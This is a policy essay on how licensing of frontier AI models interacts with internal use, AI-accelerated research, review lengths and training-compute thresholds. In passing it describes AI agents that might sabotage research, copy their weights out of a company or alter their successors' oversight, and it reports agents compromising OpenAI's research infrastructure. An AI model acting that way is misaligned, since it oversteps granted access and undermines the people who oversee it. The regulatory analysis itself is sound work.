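# Whether licensing AI models before release binds when capabilities jump inside the developer

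## What a license controls, and what a developer can do before it applies

A license is permission from an authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments require licenses for activities that can seriously harm people who take no part in them. Airlines, banks, power stations and drug makers all need permission before they operate or sell. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed licensing frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time (laws define the term differently).

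A license controls only the activity that the law names. Most licensing proposals for AI, and most laws that resemble licensing, name either the public release of a model or a training run above a certain size. Developers use their strongest models inside the company first, partly to build the next ones. If a model improves a great deal or does damage during that period, a release license does not yet apply. This raises the question of how early in development licensing can apply, and whether a regulator could do anything useful at that stage.

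### Permission and its weaker relatives

The easiest way to tell a license from other regulatory tools is by what the developer may do before the authority responds. Under a license requirement, it must wait for approval. Under a duty to notify, it can go ahead once it has informed the authority, perhaps after waiting a fixed number of days. A reporting duty requires it to send information at intervals or after an accident, and an audit has someone check its conduct against a standard, but neither makes the activity depend on approval. In a voluntary review, a government body tests the developer's model, but the developer can lawfully decline the test or disregard the result.

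*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is a white paper by two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It ranks the regulatory options from mildest to most severe: voluntary certification, legal standards enforced by fines, and licensing. Licensing is meant to prevent the breaches that fines punish afterward.

American administrative law uses the word "license" more loosely. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies act, counts registrations, certificates and memberships as licenses, along with permits and approvals. A scheme could therefore be called licensing in the United States even if the authority had to accept every company that filled in the form.

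Anderljung and colleagues note that a license can apply to an activity or to an entity. A license for releasing models doesn't restrict anything else the company does. A license for the company itself could set conditions on any of its work, including internal use, if someone writes those conditions in.

### One model, from training run to public release

A trigger is the event that makes a legal duty apply, and a law could place one at several points before a model reaches the public. To train a new model, a company first needs a cluster of thousands of specialized chips, owned or rented, and a law could require permission for the cluster itself. Training then starts from random numbers. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, explains that the model has no capabilities at that point and acquires them by processing enormous quantities of data. Engineers count the computation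 this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), so a legislature can set a training threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. The threshold comes early and is fairly easy to measure, but the regulator may have to decide before anybody knows what the finished model will be able to do.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behavior). The developer can test a checkpoint, use it or train it further, and may therefore have a usable model well before training ends. Smith would make licenses conditional on evaluations at regular intervals during training, so checkpoints would in effect trigger the evaluations.

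The next stage is internal use, also called internal deployment, in which the developer uses its own model for real work, including AI research, whether or not it ever releases the model. Release means making the model available outside the developer, either to selected partners (limited release) or to the public (public release). A release has a date, but internal use often has no clear start. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model may move gradually from experiments into work the company relies on, with no single moment of deployment. A legislature that wants internal use as a trigger therefore has to define when it starts. Kwon and Casper mention one option, a limit on the total computation the company uses to run the model.

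A developer can have a model available internally long before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, collected the available public evidence. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These cases are few and old, and internal availability is only weak evidence of heavy use. OpenAI, for example, used the Voice Engine prototype for safety research and to design safeguards. Still, the cases give a rough size for the internal-public gap, the difference in time or capability between the best model a developer uses internally and the best one the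 public can use. In these cases, a license triggered by release would have applied half a year or more after the developer had a working model.

### How internal use differs from use by customers

When customers use a frontier model, the developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, filters its content, and meters and logs access through a fixed interface. Employees can work with far fewer protections. According to Kwon and Casper, frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. Employees with the right permissions may also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, and so could direct a model toward a harmful goal through malice or carelessness.

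The larger difference is in what the model can access. A public chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but an internal research system may read the company's code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, needs permissions of this kind. Stix and colleagues argue that an internal system could even have write access to its own successor's training process or oversight mechanisms. They acknowledged in April 2025 that they had no public evidence of which permissions companies granted, so they inferred this part of their account from what the work would require. Nine months later, Kwon and Casper could at least cite Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic can connect to its own code and infrastructure.

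While a model is used only inside the company, a regulator also gets no information about it from outsiders. Once the model is public, users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors look for flaws, and the regulator can learn from all of them regardless of what the company discloses.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by the model-evaluation group METR, argued that testing a model just before release is too late to prevent harm if the developer has already been using it internally. Pre-sale tests suit products that mainly endanger the buyer, such as cars and toys, but a powerful model can harm third parties before it is released. Thieves can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, or an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) can pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotage research or copy its weights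 out of the company. METR still considered pre-release tests necessary, but it asked developers to check for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. The essay reasoned from what could happen and reported no actual case.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The best-known endorsement of licensing came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on May 16, 2023. When a senator asked what he would do about AI, he said he would set up a federal body to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and give it the power to revoke licenses, Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. "Any effort" might well have covered training and internal use. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval regulation for frontier AI, records a narrower position from his Senate testimony, support for licensing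 requirements with risk assessments before deployment. His enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," according to Fortune (2025).

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley took up the idea in a September 2023 framework, a short outline of what a law should contain. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. Because the duty applies to companies as developers, it would begin before release. But the full text, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023),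 has no provision on a developer's use of its own models. The only testing it requires for a license is testing before deployment, and it does not define "deployment".

Anderljung and colleagues explain in more detail why a release license might come too late. They distinguish a license to deploy a model widely, like drug approval, from a license to develop one. Someone can steal or leak a model before deployment. Companies also use models internally and test them on small groups before any wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Developers may never sell some models, and instead sell intellectual property they create with them. Supervising development would also help the regulator learn about the technology sooner. A development license might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

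They offered precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate for test flights, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspections, even if they never market anything. But they wanted licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder tools seemed inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risks justified, and that rules written too early might lock in a poor understanding of the technology.

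Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divided the process into hardware, training and deployment, each of which could have its own license. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would hold one to train and develop a model there, then apply for another to deploy the finished model "for use by customers." The deployment license would not cover a trained model used only by OpenAI's own staff, and the development license would cover it only if the regulator had attached conditions on internal use. Smith also described a single license, granted before development begins and dependent on good conduct throughout, which would leave less internal use uncovered.

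The white paper and Smith's article clearly covered activity before release, and the senators' framework did so by registering developers. Altman's remark is too brief to show whether his proposal did. None of them made the start of internal use a separate trigger.

### Where the rules of 2025 fall short

Kwon and Casper compared the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, state laws from California and New York, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps and traced all of them to product regulation, where a company develops a product and then sells it, and the danger is assumed to begin with the sale.

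One gap is unclear scope. A law may exempt research, define deployment as giving access to outsiders, or leave a key term undefined. The California and New York statutes, for instance, attach some duties to using a model "extensively" inside the company without saying how much use that is. A developer that uses a model to speed up work on its successor is using it as a working tool, but has every reason to call that use research.

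The rules also require assessment at a single point in time, but the model keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January. Throughout February, the company fine-tunes it daily (trains it further on its own data), connects new tools and alters the workflows around it. By March it may be a substantially different system, but no duty to disclose has arisen, because the company classed each change as minor under criteria it wrote itself. One assessed model can also split into several variants that develop separately.

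The third gap, regulators' lack of information, looks the hardest to repair because it is circular. A regulator can demand documents only after establishing that the law covers a given company and model. Until then, it cannot demand the facts it needs to establish this, such as training computation, capabilities and use. A register of developers lists companies but contains little about their models, and incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong.

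Kwon and Casper analyze legal texts to identify ways a system could escape oversight, and do not try to count the systems that have. They also concede that the gaps exist for reasons. A rule that covers internal use may also burden ordinary experiments, and developers have real trade secrets to protect, although Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drugs already handle confidential information.

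### Four tests

Closing those gaps would give a regulator a duty to enforce and the facts needed to enforce it. A license also needs an authority that can enforce a refusal. This gives four tests for any law or proposal: coverage, visibility, timing and power to stop.

Coverage means that a legal duty applies before internal use begins. A duty to report counts, though it constrains the developer less than a requirement to get permission. Visibility means that the regulator can know that a model exists, what it can do and how the company uses it. A rule can easily provide one without the other. Compulsory registration of developers, for example, provides considerable coverage but may leave the regulator with no knowledge of their models. Visibility can also be partial, as when a regulator receives only the company's own summaries and cannot check them.

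Timing means that the regulator decides soon enough to change what the developer does, and decides again when the model has changed enough to need a new decision. Smith thought speed might be the most important attribute of any AI regulator. Approving a January checkpoint in March is of little use if the company has been working with its successor since February.

Power to stop means that the regulator can lawfully halt internal use. In the United States, this power has to come from statute. The Administrative Procedure Act's section on sanctions bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order outside the jurisdiction delegated to it by law. An agency with authority over release alone could not order a developer to switch off an internal model, even if the model's test results were alarming. Kwon and Casper list other ways to enforce rules on internal use. They are fines in proportion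 to revenue, a ban on external deployment until the company complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their systems can do. All of these put pressure on the company, but none directly shuts off the model, and a ban on release puts little pressure on a developer that is content to keep its best model to itself. METR's essay notes that even an order to halt internal use ends only the danger that comes from use, because the weights remain on the company's machines, where a thief can still take them.

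## How much a model can improve while a review is under way

A developer can keep improving its models while a regulator reviews one of them. How much they improve depends on the length of the review, the usual pace of progress, and how much AI systems speed up the research.

### How AI speeds up research inside one company

Models improve because developers train them with more computation and because researchers find better methods. AI systems can't quickly create new data centers, so for now they mostly speed up the search for methods. Some of that search needs little computing power. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the text of a talk, gives the example of techniques that get more out of a model after its main training. Many of these are tricks that clever researchers think up, so a large supply of AI labor could produce them much faster even if the company had no more chips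 for experiments.

Other improvements require a longer cycle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes steps that include designing an improvement, writing tests to judge it, building the software to try it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behavior, and adding what works to a main training run. AI agents that take over some of these steps shorten the cycle, and the better model it produces can take over more of them the next time. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human help.

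The steps that AI can't yet do limit the gain, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes half of a company's research twelve times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even finishing the first half instantly would only double the pace. At Anthropic, engineers' reviews of AI-written code have become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. OpenAI expects computation to become a bigger constraint once other bottlenecks ease.

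### Why training continues during a review

While a release review keeps a finished model from customers, the company still has the model, its chips and its staff, and can start on a successor immediately. It may even have more computation for research than after a release, because it doesn't yet need chips to run the new model for customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a proposal based on this trade-off, which would slow research by making companies devote a minimum share of their computation to outside customers.

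Delaying a release deprives the developer of both revenue that could pay for more chips and records of customers' use that could help train later models. A long delay might therefore slow research, but the effect would be indirect and probably slow to arrive.

OpenAI has published figures on what happens when it restricts a model. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and computation for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On August 7, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on one model, Astra, because early evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models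 fell by another 59.2 percent but rose by 17.2 percent for other models. This increase offset about 85 percent of the loss and left the total OpenAI analyzed almost unchanged.

The figures cover one week at one company, and only some of its training. Still, the August restriction was stricter than a release review because it limited research on the model itself, and researchers found other uses for the chips. The sharp fall in July followed a shutdown of infrastructure that many projects shared. A regulator that wanted to slow development would have to restrict shared infrastructure too, since holding back a single model leaves the rest of the company's research running.

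### How much of the research AI already does

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its research and development its AI model, Claude, carries out. Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

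About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary called the company's index of Claude's share of the work the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But Claude's share can grow quickly while the company's overall pace changes little. Counting code has the same weakness. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean its models were improving eight times as fast.

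OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also reported more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had far more computation by then.

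The intern still needs considerable supervision. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably lag behind these measures.

### How much faster models are improving

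Anthropic has repeatedly tested whether AI has doubled the company's pace of development. In July 2026, it found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. On September 22, the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 5.5, reported that internal measures still showed no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, and that the model remained "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

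Six weeks later, METR, the evaluation group that had warned about internal use in 2025, reported a less reassuring result. It had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It compared how fast the company's benchmark scores had grown before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Growth since then was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR judged more broadly that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, but that the increase could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*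 (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. METR's figure of 1.9 covers acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, a simple split gives a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone, still below Anthropic's twofold mark. But Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her comment appears in the blogger thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

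Much of the evidence for acceleration came from models that the public had never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and METR had their scores. thezvi notes that someone looking only at the released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation much harder to defend. A regulator with access only to released models could therefore have missed part of the change. Reading Anthropic's own publications would not have fully solved this, because METR concluded that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

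There are good reasons to treat the estimate with caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could hand other developers "a roadmap". He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

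The measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much models have improved at other tasks. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast. On the other hand, the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae adds that METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

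In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave little weight to this number, the most dramatic one. The employees answered quickly, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. As the earlier example of Amdahl's law shows, making half the work 12 times faster makes the whole less than twice as fast.

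### The speed-ups that forecasters assume

Higher multiples come from scenarios, the best known of which is AI 2027, a detailed story about a fictional AI company that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It uses a "progress multiplier", where 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 assumes a multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026, then has one model double the pace, its successor triple it, and later systems bring it to ten times by mid-2027. These figures are assumptions in a forecast, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought that events in 2027 could run up to about five times slower or faster than they described.

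thezvi considers METR's result several months ahead of that schedule. This comparison is loose, because the scenario's multiplier applies only to better algorithms, while METR measured the growth of capabilities from all sources.

The AI Futures Project has since supposed, "for the sake of example", that going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task would take 1.5 years. On that assumption, a single 90-day review would take up about a sixth of the transition.

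### A worked example

A short formula shows how review length and research speed combine:

Gain during review = yearly rate × speed-up × days / 365

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that pace, it would rise 1.2 points (15 × 30 / 365) during a 30-day review, the length of the federal review in the United States. If research went five times as fast, it would rise 6.2 points, as much as OpenAI's models gained between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

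| Length of review | Today's pace | Twice as fast | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 points | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 30 days | 1.2 points | 2.5 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| 90 days | 3.7 points | 7.4 | 18.5 | 37.0 |

Multiplying the days in the table by the speed-up shows how long the same progress would take at today's pace. Thirty days at five times the speed equal 150 days, or about five months. Ninety days at ten times the speed equal almost two and a half years.

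The starting rate of 15 points a year is for the best models across the industry, so it already includes any acceleration that has reached those models. METR's 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's pace to its own earlier pace, on a slightly different index. Multiplying the two would count some of the same acceleration twice, so the "twice as fast" column means twice today's pace and doesn't describe Anthropic in 2026.

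The formula also assumes that the speed-up stays constant and that the developer works at full speed throughout the review. High multiples might not last. AI 2027 illustrates this with a hundredfold speed-up, under which the cost of training a model like GPT-4 would halve every 3.65 days instead of every year. It expected perhaps five to ten halvings before researchers ran into limits, so the burst would end within 18 to 37 days. (Cheaper training also weakens licenses that depend on the amount of computation.) The largest number in the table, 37 points, is the least reliable because it requires a tenfold pace to hold for three months.

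Progress is also less steady than the formula implies. A developer may gain little for weeks and then finish a training run that produces a large jump. If a review ends the day before that run finishes, it will look timely, but a delay of one day would make it look out of date.

Index points are also a poor guide to danger. A small rise in the overall score could include gains in the hacking or biology skills that worry a regulator, while a large rise could come mostly from harmless tasks. The example shows how out of date a review might become, but not whether the newer model is unsafe.

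### How long outside tests have taken

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. That is about four calendar weeks, close to the 30-day row of the table.

Outside testers have usually had less time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the access times that companies and testers had made public. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is a useful guide but not a definitive record. It also omits tests whose length nobody disclosed.

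The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a week. METR had seven days with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. It got access to GPT-5 four weeks before the August 2025 release and worked on the evaluation for three of those weeks. Testers of GPT-4o may have had about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, but miclchen inferred that figure from the dates of the whole testing program. More recently, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through remote access over 10 business days, focusing on whether the model could dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research.

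At today's pace, models improve by little more than half a point on the Epoch index during a two-week test, so the developer's next model will rarely be far ahead when the results arrive. The more immediate problem is that such short tests may be too shallow. Apollo Research, for instance, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed significant time to develop the necessary experiments.

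A longer review lets evaluators look deeper, but it also gives the developer more time to improve its models, and faster research means they improve more in each extra week. At ten times today's pace, models would improve by 2.9 points during a seven-day test, more than twice as much as they do now during a 30-day review. METR's examination of Anthropic, which went much deeper than an ordinary pre-release test, took about 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training at least one more model before it ended.

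## Licenses tied to training compute

A regulator could gain time by requiring a license before any training run that would use more than a set amount of computation, or "compute". This is possible because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it. The requirement would apply before both internal use and release, so nobody would have to decide when experiments with a finished model had become deployment.

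### How to count the computation

The simplest way to estimate training compute is to multiply the speed of the chips by their number and the length of the run. One Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A run of 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) would occupy about 5,300 of these chips for ten weeks, and 10^26 operations would occupy about 53,000. Real runs need more chips, since chips rarely work at full speed.

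A developer can also estimate total training compute from its plans. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute is typically proportional to model size multiplied by the number of training examples.

Heim and Koessler add that companies that rent out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing its code or data. This would ease the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described, in which a regulator can't demand facts about a model until it has shown that the law covers that model. Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler roughly estimate that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most small companies and universities.

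### What the main thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and it can argue against the classification, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. This duty to notify can begin while companies are still planning a large run, because they reserve chips well in advance, PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. The developer also has other duties, including evaluations and security, but it doesn't need an answer from the Commission before it trains the model.

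President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the US figure ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training above it, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), no known model had reached the US figure at the end of 2024, while around 20 appeared to have passed the European one.

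California's legislature also set a threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed. The state's later statute on frontier models kept that threshold and attached publishing and reporting duties to it.

None of these rules requires permission to train a model, so none is a license. A legislature could require a license at the same compute thresholds, but the license would then rely on compute to measure what a model can do. The Commission's guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and use it because regulators have no better measure that is as easy to check.

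### Gains that the count can miss

Researchers keep finding model designs and training methods that reach the same capability with less compute. A developer that adopts them may fall below a compute threshold without trying to avoid regulation. European legislators expected such advances, and Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when improvements in algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

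A model can also gain a great deal from post-training, which follows its pre-training on huge amounts of data and includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected examples. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch attributes this to methods that developers began using around September 2024 to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. It estimates that these methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

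These estimates come from outside the company, and the saving varies by benchmark. They also don't show that GPT-5 fell below any legal threshold. But a tenfold saving is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds, and it came from one family of techniques.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch found that most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which compounds to more than fiftyfold. Some of the models that used the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform rival companies' best models. A high threshold could therefore cover an unexceptional model and miss a more capable one trained with less compute.

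Epoch expected the pattern to end and thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1 percent of the pre-training total would match that total in eight months, and further growth would then be as expensive as growth in pre-training.

This affects which compute regulators should count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and developers repeat it many times. That advice now looks out of date, since they wrote before reasoning models appeared. The EU's total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces), according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. A fuller count helps, but it wouldn't have reversed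 the GPT-5 result, because Epoch's comparison already included post-training.

The EU's list doesn't settle how to count compute for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The compute used to generate that output counts. Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should also include the compute used to train the larger one, which could be far greater. If the total excludes it, a capable small model may fall low on the compute scale only because the developer used most of the compute behind its abilities to train the larger model.

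Pistillo and Villalobos note that neither the American order nor the AI Act counts the computation a model uses when it works on a task, although more of it can substitute for some training. The limit on total running computation that Kwon and Casper mentioned would count this computation directly.

Experiments can also escape a compute threshold, because it applies to each model separately. A thousand runs of 10^23 FLOP use as much computation in total as one run of 10^26, but no single model comes near the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Research consists largely of such runs. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. The 2023 order partly allowed for this by also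 requiring companies to report computing clusters above a certain capacity, regardless of how they divided up their runs.

### How quickly a fixed number loses its meaning

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor every year. The time it takes to fall tenfold, from the American figure to the European one, is then:

Years = 1 / log10(yearly factor)

| Assumed yearly fall | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
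|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The four rates are assumptions that cover a wide range. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on algorithmic efficiency, and no agreement on which test of performance to use or at what stage to apply it. The choice of test matters because a new technique may save a lot of compute on mathematics but very little on general knowledge. A yearly average also hides any sudden steps in progress, such as the one reasoning models seem to have brought.

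Even the slowest rate is a problem for a law that changes slowly. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a capability falls 3-fold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. If it falls 60-fold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^23 after the same two years. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose only above 10^23.

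Automated research could shorten these times further. If AI let researchers find such savings twice as fast, a 3-fold yearly fall would become 9-fold, and all the times in the table would halve.

Lowering the threshold at the rate of algorithmic progress would keep it at a constant level of capability, but Heim and Koessler doubt that regulators should always do this. As training gets cheaper, a falling threshold starts to cover startups and academics who could never have afforded the original training run. A given capability may also become less dangerous as defenses improve. They treat the rate of algorithmic progress as the fastest a threshold might need to fall, and suggest that American regulators reconsider theirs at least every couple of months.

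### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts its training material, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but each correlation is loose. They therefore want a threshold to be only an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. Evaluations of each model would then determine which safeguards it needs.

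They also argue that the alternatives are worse at this first step. A regulator can't test capabilities before training, and a developer can choose favorable tests or design a model to score badly. Effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms, follows capability more closely, but an outsider would need the developer's research secrets to calculate it.

This is a good defense of using thresholds to find companies. Automated research on fixed hardware is a harder test. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, well above both figures, the regulator learns about the company and the model. But the developer could then spend the next year using AI agents to improve its methods, without buying more chips.

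If the developer then trains a successor with the same amount of compute, the threshold applies again and the regulator learns of the new run, but the reported number is still 2 × 10^26 operations. If algorithms had become six times as efficient, the successor would be as capable as a model that took 1.2 × 10^27 operations under the old methods, and the regulator couldn't tell this from the count. A duty to report the size of the cluster wouldn't help either, because the cluster hasn't changed.

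The developer might instead improve the original model with another 5 × 10^24 operations, 2.5 percent of the first run. The model would already be above the threshold, so a license triggered by crossing it would require no new decision. In the EU, a company that changes another company's model significantly enough becomes responsible for it. The EU generally presumes that changes are significant enough if they use more than one-third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If a licensing law applied that test to a developer's own changes, this developer could use up to about 6.7 × 10^25 operations before the model was presumed to be new.

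A small model built only for AI research could fall below the 10^25 threshold even if it sped up the company's work more than the large one did. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but it first has to learn that the model exists. Recital 111 lists autonomy and access to tools among the factors the Commission may consider.

Heim and Koessler offer a partial answer, since they recommend evaluating improved versions periodically and whenever they amount to a new family of models. But they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken slowly. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which gives some reason to doubt that expectation. A training compute threshold could not have detected the acceleration, even though Anthropic is the kind of company it is meant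 to identify.

A license tied to compute could still be useful if crossing the threshold once placed the developer under lasting conditions. The regulator could require new evaluations at fixed intervals, or whenever internal tests showed a large gain, regardless of how much compute the latest run used. Without such conditions, the regulator would decide only once, before training, when the model can't yet do anything, and would have no further say until another run crossed the threshold.

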